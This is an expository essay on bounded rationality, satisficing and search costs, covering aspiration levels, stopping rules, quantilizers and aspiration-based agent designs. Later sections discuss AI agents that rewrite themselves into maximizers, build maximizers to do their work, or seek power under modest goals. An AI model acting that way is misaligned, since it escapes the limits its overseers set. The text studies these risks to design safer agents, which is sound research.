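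Russell and Subramanian also studied simple agents that choose from a fixed set of decision procedures. When every second of delay costs the same, the best program runs the one procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its time. Suppose a quick procedure finds an action worth 10 in 1 second, a careful one finds an action worth 50 in 10 seconds, and an exhaustive one finds an action worth 60 in 100 seconds. If each second costs 1, the careful procedure is best, with 40 left after costs, while the exhaustive one would lose 40. If each second costs 0.1, the exhaustive procedure is best, with 50 left compared with 49 for the careful one. As the cost per second falls from 1, the agent keeps using the careful procedure until the cost reaches about 0.11, then switches to the exhaustive one.

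An agent can do well without knowing how long it has to think. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs a series of procedures, designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and acts on the best answer so far when the actual deadline arrives. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline. If there is no deadline but time costs money, the program still needs a threshold for how good an answer must be before it stops.

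### How closely people match the theory

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They rank mental strategies by the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the time and attention used, which the person could have spent on something else. Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, has five steps:

1. Describe what some part of the mind does as a problem with an ideal solution.
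2. Suppose a set of methods the mind could use to approximate that solution, with the cost of each and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the method that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used this method to study how people plan. Planning can't be observed directly, so they used mouse clicks to represent it. Participants chose among six three-step routes through a map of 12 locations, each hiding a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Before setting off, they could uncover any location for 1 point, and each click stood for thinking about one possible destination. Uncovering all 12 would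 reveal the best route, worth about 15.3 points on average, but would leave only 3.3 after subtracting the 12 points for clicks. The researchers computed the optimal strategy exactly. It stops sooner and averages 9.33 points.

They recruited 60 people online, excluded nine for not following the instructions or failing a comprehension test, and gave the rest 30 problems each. The average score was 6.54 points, about 70 per cent of the optimum. The participants made the best moves given what they had uncovered in 98.6 per cent of problems, so nearly all of the loss came from how they planned. Their choices about what to uncover and when to stop achieved 86.8 per cent of the highest possible value of computation. Stopping too early made up 28.3 per cent of their departures from the optimal strategy, and stopping too late made up 6.3 per cent. In the remaining cases they uncovered a different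 location from the one the optimal strategy would have chosen.

The optimal strategy predicted people's clicks better than any of the five other planning strategies that Callaway and colleagues tested, but it explained only a modest part of the variation. Individuals achieved anywhere from 0 to 98.5 per cent of the possible value of computation. Another weakness is that the experiment made thinking visible by turning it back into inspection. Participants paid to see hidden rewards, as Pandora does, and the experiment didn't measure the mental effort of deciding where to click.

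In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million online chess games. They estimated how much thinking would help in each position by comparing the moves a chess program picks after a shallow search and after a deep one. Players took longer over positions where the deep search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among better players. People therefore think longer when thinking is more useful, at least in a game they know well, but they may still think too much or too little overall. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on simple visual judgements in which people gathered more evidence than was optimal, whereas the route planners gathered too little.

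In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that a serious version of the theory must assume that people balance effort against the quality of their decisions optimally, and that common sense shows they don't. They also gave examples of memory failures that limited capacity doesn't explain. Lieder and Griffiths replied that people are not perfectly resource-rational and may be far from it in some situations. Balancing effort and quality perfectly in every case would take an enormous amount of thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes overthink. A strategy should be judged by how well it works on average in the environment to which it is adapted. Human memory, for example, may have adapted to finding the way and dealing with other people rather than to memorising ten-digit numbers.

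This reply answers the objection but makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any mistake to the time or effort needed to avoid it, or to an environment that no longer exists. Lieder and Griffiths accept that successful predictions can show that the method is useful but not that people are resource-rational. The theory describes how a competent agent with given limits would search, and a particular person may stop much earlier or later.

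### The price of an unlikely option

Instead of pricing each step of thinking, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a single charge on the result. Their agent starts with a *base distribution*, p0, which gives the probability that it would pick each option without thinking about how good the option is. Thinking replaces these probabilities with new ones, p, and the agent pays more the further p departs from p0. It chooses p to maximize

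Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is a standard measure of how far p is from p0, and 1/β is the cost per unit of it. The logarithm follows from assuming that it costs more to narrow the options to a less likely set, and that the costs of successive stages add up. For example, narrowing the options to a tenth three times leaves one in 1,000 and should cost three times as much as doing it once. The cost must be a logarithm because the probabilities multiply while the costs add.

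At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. This means that U(x) − (1/β) log(p(x)/p0(x)) must be the same for every option, which rearranges to

p(x) ∝ p0(x)·exp(βU(x))

When β is 0, the agent can't do any thinking, so it follows its base distribution. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes certain to choose the best option, as long as that option's base probability isn't zero. If it is zero, p is zero too, so the agent never chooses an option it could not have come up with, however easy thinking becomes.

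Suppose one option has a base probability of 0.001 and a utility of 10, and all the others have a utility of 0.

| β | Price of thinking (1/β) | Chance of choosing the rare option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 96% |

When the price of computation falls from 4 to 2, the agent still chooses an ordinary option 87 per cent of the time. At a price of 1, it almost always chooses the extreme option. Every increase of 0.25 in β multiplies the odds of that choice by about 12, but the odds start at 999 to 1 against, so the extreme option is still rare after the first increase. An agent's past behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act after a small fall in the price.

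The change is even more abrupt with a heavy tail. Suppose the base distribution is the earlier Pareto with exponent 2, where any draw above 10,000 counts as 10,000. Halving the price from 1,000 to 500 raises the chance that the agent picks the maximum from 0.02 per cent to about 75 per cent. In the previous section, where the agent drew options at random, a tenfold cut in search cost raised the average outcome from 2 per cent of the maximum to only 17 per cent.

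These results differ because cost rises with rarity at different rates in the two models. A random searcher needs 1,000 looks on average to find an option with a probability of one in 1,000, and a million looks if the probability is one in a million. Under the charge that Ortega and Braun propose, singling out the second option costs only about twice as much as singling out the first. In the table's example, the agent has an even chance of choosing the rare option at a price of about 1.45. If the option's base probability were one in a million, the price would have to fall to about 0.72 to keep the chance even, whereas the cost per look would have to fall a thousandfold to make a random search worthwhile.

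A logarithmic charge suits an agent that can rule out half the remaining options at each step, as in a guessing game where ten yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one option in 1,000. Most real searches probably fall between this and random search. An agent that gets better at guiding its search can come closer to halving the options at each step, even if computing gets no cheaper.

### Deciding how to decide

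All these theories are open to the objection that deciding how much to think also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount straight away, or first choose a method for deciding, or first think about how to choose the method, and so on with no obvious place to stop. If finding the best amount takes too much thought, it seems inconsistent to assume that they find the best method. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, notes that people do stop somewhere in daily life, and that the difficulty is to explain what makes this rational.

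Lipman answers the charge of inconsistency mathematically. He starts with the agent's possible actions, adds every way the agent could think about them, then adds every way it could think about those ways of thinking, and so on. He proves that if this sequence continues long enough, possibly beyond all the finite stages, it reaches a set of options to which the next stage adds nothing new. This set already includes every way the agent could improve its view of its options, so the agent can take whichever option seems best to it. The agent never has to work through the sequence, which Lipman uses only to construct the model.

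Thorstad objects that such elaborate decision problems have little to do with the ones people with limited minds face. The result also doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be completely wrong, so an agent can choose what seems best to it and still miss nearly everything of value.

A more practical reply is that somebody or something else has already done the optimizing. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer does this by choosing the program. In Lieder and Griffiths's, people acquire simple rules through evolution, childhood development and learning, including rules for choosing between rules, so they can act without calculating the value of each thought. This stops the regress but makes the agent dependent on past conditions. If thinking suddenly takes much less time or effort, an agent with inherited habits may keep stopping too early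 until it learns or somebody redesigns it.

Simple rules don't by themselves prevent an endless series of decisions about how best to decide. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues had argued that their quick rules of thumb escape this regress, but Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replied that in some cases these rules also lead to it. Thorstad argues for judging a way of thinking separately from the answer it produces, so an agent can allot its effort reasonably and still reach an irrational answer or choose a poor option.

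Thorstad also observes that each further level of deliberation quickly takes more effort and soon adds little. If so, an agent can usually stop after a level or two without losing much, and the regress is a greater problem for defining perfect rationality than for searching well.

### Stopping rules for language models

Deciding when to stop can take very little computation in practice. Kalayci and colleagues based a language-model program on Pandora's rule, and one processor core can recalculate the program's stopping point more than 100 times a second. This takes negligible time compared with generating and scoring the answers.

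They tested the program on 200 prompts with four fairly small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and two scoring models. For each of the 1,600 combinations, they generated 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders. The program's saving of 15 to 35 per cent over best-of-n was largest when the quality target was highest. When both methods generated the same number of answers on average, the program's best answer won more than 54 per cent of comparisons at most of the costs tested. The program does better because some prompts produce a good answer within a few tries, so a fixed n wastes the rest, while others need more than n tries.

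Best-of-n doesn't reach the best answer a model could give, so we can learn little from a match with it about how far the answers still fall short. The quality scores also come from models trained to predict what people prefer, and Kalayci and colleagues didn't check whether people found the answers equally useful.

Their measure of value also guarantees that stopping early loses little. They set a benchmark at the estimated 99th percentile of each model's scores on a prompt, and counted any answer above it as equal to one exactly at it. About one answer in 100 reaches that benchmark, so even if generating answers required no resources, a searcher that knew the benchmark would have no reason to continue past the first success, which takes about 100 tries on average. This is sensible for a chatbot, whose users may not care about the difference between an excellent answer and a slightly better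 one. For an agent that values ever more severe outcomes without limit, the rarest 1 per cent of options could contain most of what it wants, and it would keep searching as each try required fewer resources.

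## Satisficing as a stopping rule

The benchmark that Kalayci and colleagues used for language models treats every answer above a certain mark as equally good. Simon based a general theory of choice on the same simplification. In his simplest model, an agent counts an outcome as satisfactory if it reaches the agent's *aspiration level*. The agent examines its options one after another and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon described this procedure in 1955 but named it only a year later, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research.

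Simon gives the example of someone selling a house who would accept $15,000. He argues that the seller can reasonably treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, despite obviously preferring the larger one, because offers often come one at a time. The seller must then answer the $16,000 offer without knowing whether a $25,000 one will follow. Or money above a certain amount may make little difference to the seller. An agent that wants ever more severe outcomes never reaches a point where more makes little difference, but it too may have to settle for an option before it knows what else is available.

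An agent can also set a separate minimum for each quality it cares about, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, so it doesn't have to convert them all into a single score.

### How the aspiration level changes

Simon did not specify exactly how the aspiration level rises after easy searches and falls after hard ones. Suppose the options again have severities from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and an agent with an aspiration level of 500 makes a series of choices. If it finds a satisfactory option within four looks, it raises its level by 50 for the next choice. Otherwise, it lowers its level by 50 and reconsiders the options it has seen.

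| Choice | Aspiration level | Severities found, in order | Option taken | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 310, 640 | 640 | 550 |
| 2 | 550 | 720 | 720 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 450, 130, 880 | 880 | 650 |
| 4 | 650 | 200, 590, 410, 620 | 620 | 600 |

In the fourth choice, the option with severity 620 is unsatisfactory until the agent lowers its level to 600. The agent would have accepted an option of 510 in the first choice but rejected it in the second. A rational searcher who knows the distribution and faces a fixed search cost never changes its mind in this way.

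Simon also wrote that an agent can respond to failure by keeping its aspiration level and considering a wider range of options instead. More persistent agents rely on this more. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the given options and tried to invent safer ones.

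Van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer’s Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, measured how people's aspiration levels change during a search. In an online experiment, 428 people bought unnamed products in simulated shops, and each visit to a new shop cost them 5 or 20 euros of play money. After each price they turned down, they stated the most they would now pay, with a lower limit meaning a higher aspiration. A person's limit fell by 78 cents for each euro that the best price so far was below it, but rose by only 35 cents for each euro that the best price was above it.

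People therefore seemed to raise their standards after good finds faster than they lowered them after bad ones. However, the evidence for this difference is weak once the analysis accounts for each person having given many related answers. The searches were also short, averaging 2.34 shops.

### Is satisficing just optimal stopping?

When an agent knows the distribution of values and pays a fixed cost per look, its best rule is to stop once it finds an option worth at least the reservation value, which works like an aspiration level. Dean's lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (2017) show this for a buyer on a car lot with a limited number of cars. If one car is left, the buyer should inspect it only if the best car so far is worth less than the reservation value. If two are left and the best so far is below that value, inspecting one more is already worthwhile. If the best is above it,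 the buyer would stop after the next look whatever it revealed, so that look isn't worth its cost. The same reasoning applies to any number of remaining cars, so the threshold stays the same.

In the earlier example of 1,000 options that cost 2 each to examine, a satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 937 would make the same choices as a perfectly rational searcher.

Some economists conclude that satisficing is optimizing with search costs included. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon knew the two could be formally equivalent, having published a rational model of selling a house in the appendix to the 1955 article. In that model, the seller has a deadline, and the lowest price worth accepting on any day is what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing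 optimally.

Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and must take the third if they refuse the first two. The third offer is worth $50,000 on average, so the seller should accept anything above $50,000 on the second day. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth $62,500 on average, so the seller should accept a first offer only if it is at least that high. The threshold falls from $62,500 to $50,000 although the seller learns nothing new about the market, so a falling threshold isn't proof of satisficing.

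Simon objected that a seller needs almost complete information about future offers to do this calculation. He thought that a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust the price until an offer was acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. He allowed in the lecture that a price adjusted this way might eventually match the one that is optimal after accounting for search costs.

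Satisficing and optimal stopping may therefore lead to the same choices in a stable world, but they differ when conditions change. If the cost of a look in the example falls from 2 to 0.5, the rational threshold rises from 937 to 969 as soon as the agent learns of the new cost. A satisficer keeps its old level until experience leads it to expect more.

A rational searcher and a satisficer also differ when they don't know the distribution. The rational searcher has beliefs about what the distribution might be and revises them after each look, as in Kohn and Shavell's model. The satisficer needs no such beliefs, because it adjusts its aspiration level directly to what it finds.

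A threshold based only on experience can still be optimal. Suppose an agent wants the single best option, can't return to one it has rejected, and can tell only how each option ranks against those it has already seen. Its best strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent of options and then take the first one that is better than all of them. Artinger and colleagues count this as satisficing, with the best of the early options serving as the aspiration level.

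### When satisficing is rational

Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing is rational depends on how much the agent can know. Under *risk*, the agent knows all its options, all their possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under *uncertainty*, it can't list everything that might happen. Some problems are also *intractable*, meaning the agent has all the information but can't compute the best answer. For example, finding the shortest route through 50 cities means choosing among more than 10<sup>62</sup> possible routes.

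If an agent faces only risk and can compare all its options without search costs, satisficing does worse than optimizing. If such an agent has search costs, satisficing can be optimal, provided that the aspiration level equals the reservation value. Under uncertainty or intractability, no method is best in general, and a simple rule sometimes beats a sophisticated one.

This is partly because simple rules save time and computing, but they can also be more accurate. The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

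error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they would change if the method learned from a different sample of data. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A sophisticated method can have little bias, but when data are scarce it has high variance because it fits random variation in its sample. A fixed rule of thumb has no variance, so it predicts better in that case if its bias is small enough.

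Investors who divide their money equally among shares follow a simple rule that uses no data. Artinger and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard optimizing method would need about 250 years of stock market data to beat this rule with 25 shares, and 500 years with 50. They also cite tests on 63 datasets in which simple rules did well when data were limited but lost their advantage as the samples grew.

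Much of this evidence supports simple rules in general rather than satisficing in particular. Dividing money equally involves no search and no aspiration level, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of used-car dealers is closer to Simon's model. Nearly all the dealers in one study started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers waited less time before each reduction in areas with more competitors and more people.

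An agent planning something new and harmful may face great uncertainty, which could make satisficing rational. Lower search costs weaken this reason to satisfice if they let the agent sample many options and learn how their values are distributed. But the sample helps only if conditions stay the same. If defenders change what they protect, for example, even a large number of earlier results may mislead the agent.

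### A laboratory test

It is hard to tell from someone's final choice whether they satisficed, because any choice is consistent with some aspiration level and some order of search. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, therefore recorded how people's choices changed while they searched. They found that most people examined options one at a time and stopped when they reached one above a certain value.

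Students at New York University chose among sums of money written as arithmetic in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had three or seven operations. The researchers knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. In a first experiment with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38 per cent of the time and earned an average of $3.12, or 17 per cent, less than they could have. With 40 options of seven operations, they missed the best option 65 per cent of the time.

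In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection whenever they liked during a two-minute round. The computer picked a random moment in the round, and the option selected at that moment was the one that counted for payment. The students therefore had a reason to keep their best find selected at all times. For 68 of them, the changes were mostly to more valuable options, which is what one would expect if they worked out each value before moving on. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these 68 students stopped searching:

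| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A single threshold for each type of list correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78 per cent with the harder ones. Random stopping would have matched the threshold half the time. A fixed search time fitted poorly because students who found a valuable option early stopped early.

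The thresholds were lower for harder sums, as optimal stopping predicts when each look takes more effort. But they were also higher for longer lists, which optimal stopping doesn't predict, because the students had seen a graph of the distribution of values and the length of a list doesn't affect what one more look is worth. The result fits Simon's idea that people want more when more is available. Part of the difference between short and long lists may come from the estimation method, because a student who checked all ten sums on a short list but miscalculated the best one would look like someone with a low aspiration level.

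Under the payment rule, further searching became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on, so a rational student's threshold should have fallen. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that it did, and suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many situations. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing.

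### What cheaper search does to a satisficer

Lower search costs will raise a satisficer's aspiration level if that level depends on what is easy to find. Simon suggested that the cost of getting better information about the options could measure how easy the search is.

The agent in the first table shows how large the effect could be. If it adjusts its level in small enough steps, the level settles near 840, where the agent has an even chance of finding a satisfactory option in four looks. If looks become ten times cheaper and the agent spends the same amount on each choice, it can take 40 looks and its level settles near 980.

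The level can rise much further when the options are heavy-tailed. With the earlier Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a tenfold fall in cost raises it from about 2.5 to 7.6, and another raises it to 24. Like any searcher on a fixed budget, the satisficer gains only about threefold from each tenfold fall in cost, whereas a rational searcher's reservation value rises tenfold.

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) studies whether a satisficer can end up at the maximum. The agent in the paper repeatedly chooses among the same few options and learns about each one only by choosing it. Its aspiration level gradually moves towards the best average result it has had from any option. Suppose three options always yield 10, 50 and 90 respectively, and the agent starts with an aspiration level of 5 and first tries the option that yields 10. This result satisfies the agent, so its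 level moves towards 10 and it never tries the other options.

An agent might settle on an option that yields 10, but occasionally raise the level it considers good enough to 5 above its best average result. At a level of 15, that option is no longer good enough, so the agent tries others and eventually finds one that yields 90. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if these increases become rarer and rarer but never stop, the agent almost always chooses the best option in the long run, even if each option's results vary randomly. The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and it doesn't apply to someone who gets only one attempt.

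Other people's success may also raise an agent's aspirations. Artinger and colleagues describe research showing that firms set targets partly based on other firms' performance. If people who intend harm do the same, seeing others succeed with easier search may lead them to aim higher, even if they never use it themselves.

An outside need, however, can keep the aspiration level fixed. An extortionist who owes $50,000 still needs $50,000 when schemes that would bring in more become easier to find. Easier search helps them find an adequate scheme sooner, but doesn't make the first adequate scheme they find more severe on average.

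Easier search can still make harm more common in such cases. Suppose only one option in 10,000 is good enough and a person can examine 100. They have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that is good enough. If they can examine 10,000 instead, the chance rises to 63 per cent. Many more people with fixed needs would succeed, though each would do about as much harm as those who succeeded before.

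## Does aiming for enough rule out extreme outcomes?

An aspiration level sets a minimum for what an agent will accept, but no maximum. A satisficer takes the first adequate option it finds, so the extortionist who needs $50,000 may choose a scheme that brings in $5 million if it turns up before one that brings in $60,000.

Suppose an agent draws options at random and takes the first with a severity of at least 10. If severities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the option it accepts has an average severity of 11. If they follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5, the average is 30. In the Pareto case, about 3 per cent of accepted options have a severity above 100, and these account for nearly a third of the total harm.

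The exponential and Pareto cases differ more as the aspiration level rises. An exponential value that passes the level exceeds it by 1 on average, however high the level is. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, a value that passes the level averages three times the level, so an agent that wants at least 100 gets 300 on average.

The order of the search also matters. An agent that starts with the smallest schemes and works upwards will stop just above its aspiration level, however heavy the tail. People may often search this way if small schemes are the easiest to think of. But a language model asked for ideas may give them in an order unrelated to size.

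### Satisficers that become or build maximizers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can modify itself may be as dangerous as a maximizer. Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If that level is nine expected paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. If reaching the level takes a complicated strategy, it may be simpler for the satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. This should work at least as well, because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

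A commenter called BruceyB described a satisficer, Sally, who can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten and expect nine on average. Another commenter replied that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. In this game, though, it would act just like a maximizer.

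Other commenters objected to the definition. Armstrong's satisficer aims for a set *expected* number of paperclips, so it would be content with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> of them. The commenters thought it more natural for a satisficer to place no value on paperclips beyond the ninth. Such an agent would reject the gamble, and it gains nothing by turning into something that wants more. Armstrong considers this agent a maximizer already, because it maximizes its chance of having nine paperclips. It can always become slightly surer of having nine by recounting them or guarding them better.

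One commenter proposed penalizing the agent for effort, so that it values the number of paperclips minus the effort of getting them. It would then stop counting when the extra certainty from another count isn't worth the effort, much as a rational searcher stops looking. This works only if the penalty covers everyone's effort. Suppose making nine paperclips takes 5 units of the agent's own effort, and building a maximizer to make them takes 1. If the penalty covers only the agent's own effort, the agent has a reason to build the maximizer, which may carry on after the agent has what it wanted. Similarly, a person who wants a moderate result might tell an AI agent to get as much as it can, because that is easier than describing what would be enough.

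A satisficer will take an extreme action only if it finds one before a more ordinary action that is good enough. Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing permits extreme actions, which is weaker than the claim in his article's title.

### Modest goals and power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found another reason for concern by counting goals. They use a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six possible goals, one for each way to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best under two of these goals and surviving is best under four, because surviving leaves two outcomes open.

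Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose an agent chooses between a small set of outcomes and a large one. Its decision procedure is *retargetable* if, for every goal that leads it to the small set, rearranging that goal's utilities can give *n* other goals that lead it to the large set. If no two of the original goals share any of these rearrangements, at least *n* times as many goals lead to the large set as to the small one. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

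The proof doesn't assume that the agent picks the best outcome, so it also applies to many agents that don't. An online post with the same title, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among them. Suppose Pac-Man counts any utility of at least 5 as enough and picks at random among the outcomes that qualify. He is certain to survive in two of the six assignments, and equally likely to survive or die in the other four.

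Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent seeks power when it moves to a position from which it could achieve a wide range of goals. Staying alive is an example, and acquiring money would usually be another. An agent with a low aspiration level may therefore still take drastic steps if most of the adequate outcomes require power.

The main objection is that the theorem weights every rearrangement of a goal equally, but people choose the goals they give to AI systems and may rule out many of the worrying ones. The theorem also doesn't measure how much power an agent would seek. Avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man, for example, is much less extreme than overpowering people. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions how much such results can support the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival.

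### Choosing at random from the best options

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a version of satisficing that does limit how likely extreme actions are, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a human would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best 10 per cent. At *q* = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

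The limit follows directly from this definition. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by *q*:

p(a) = p0(a)/q for the actions it keeps, and 0 for the rest

No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. It follows that for any kind of harm c(a) that an action might do,

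Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p0(a)c(a)

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may always choose an action that a human would almost never take. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If no action's probability may exceed p0(a)/q, where p0(a) is its probability under the base distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility by giving the best actions that full probability.

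Quantilizers also partly answer Armstrong. If humans given some task would build a maximizer one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten million.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method works best when people rarely cause the harms that the utility function omits, but a single action could cause an enormous amount of harm. If no action could do much hidden harm, maximizing gives a better result. If even ordinary human actions could do unlimited hidden harm, imitating them is the only way to keep the risk from growing. The article suggests that this last case applies to AI systems with broad, open-ended tasks, because ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects there.

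Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that makes six separate decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Turner (2022) proved in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem about power also covers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every plan the same probability, and conjectured that it covers some others. A base distribution in which power-seeking plans are rare may avoid the problem.

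Someone who wants to do as much harm as possible would not choose to use a quantilizer, but anyone who searches by random sampling may be using one without knowing it. The satisficer at the start of this section draws options at random and takes the first with a severity of at least 10, so its choice is a random draw from the top of its base distribution. In the Pareto case, about 3.2 per cent of options reach 10, so no option becomes more than about 32 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In the exponential case, only one option in 22,000 reaches 10, so an option can become 22,000 times as likely. A comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggests building one from a language model in much the same way. The developer would sample some answers to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, then generate new ones until one beats that score.

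This limit equals the average number of draws for any agent that samples at random until an option passes a fixed threshold, including a rational searcher with a reservation value. In the earlier table, when search cost fell tenfold, the agent facing a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 made a hundred times as many draws. The most that its search could multiply the chance of any one outcome therefore also rose a hundredfold.

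### Rare outcomes under best-of-n

Best-of-n has a similar limit. Let *p* be the probability that a single draw produces a particular rare outcome. The agent can choose that outcome only if it appears at least once in *n* draws. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances for each draw:

P(chosen) ≤ p + p + … + p = np

The search therefore makes the outcome at most *n* times as likely. This holds whatever the agent's goal, even if it wants that outcome most. The table applies this limit to an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance per draw.

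| Number of draws | Upper limit (np) | Chance that the outcome appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | none | 99.995% |

With 100 draws, the agent chooses the outcome at most one time in 10,000. With a million draws, this upper limit is 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out, and an agent that ranks the outcome highest would choose it 63 per cent of the time.

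As computing gets cheaper, the limit rises in proportion. A $100 budget pays for 100 draws at $1 each, or a million at a hundredth of a cent each. An extreme outcome is no more common in any single draw, but the same $100 can make it up to a million times as likely as it is in one draw, instead of up to 100 times.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers best-of-n sampling as a practical way to build a quantilizer from a language model. It concludes that taking more samples makes the system both more capable and more dangerous, but that the gain in capability is small for the computing required. On Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, the best of 100 samples scores about 6.6 bits, and the best of a million scores only about 20. The article predicts that developers would gain more capability from a larger or better-trained model.

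A better model can also make the rare outcome more common. If a new model produces it once in 1,000 draws instead of once in a million, the limit for 100 draws rises from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent. Changing the instructions may have a similar effect. The article's example is asking the model to answer as an unusually capable person, which improves its answers but makes bad outcomes more likely.

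The limit also fails when the agent uses earlier results to guide later draws. Suppose an option has 20 parts with two versions each, and a random draw gets the best version of every part about one time in a million. Forty random draws would find this combination at most one time in 26,000. If the agent can judge each part separately, it needs to examine only 40 versions, two for each part, to be sure of finding the best combination.

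### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project, a group of volunteers led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs AI agents that aim for a target instead of a minimum. In the project's example, a system that manages the climate would keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, instead of maximizing some function of temperature and GDP. The project decided against satisficing because a satisficer still treats a higher score on its objective as better. Even partly increasing an imperfect objective can cause harm that the objective doesn't account for.

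*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. It can achieve any value in between by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between the plan with the lowest expected total and the plan with the highest. But this method can be disastrous. To average 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, the agent would choose the plan for 100 one time in ten. An agent controlling the climate could meet its target for the average temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

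At each step, the project's own algorithm gives every available action a target within the range that would still be achievable after taking it. It then picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target equal the current one. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target to the new situation and repeats. For example, if an agent wants four apples on average but the market sells them only in packs of three, it can't buy exactly four, so it buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3.

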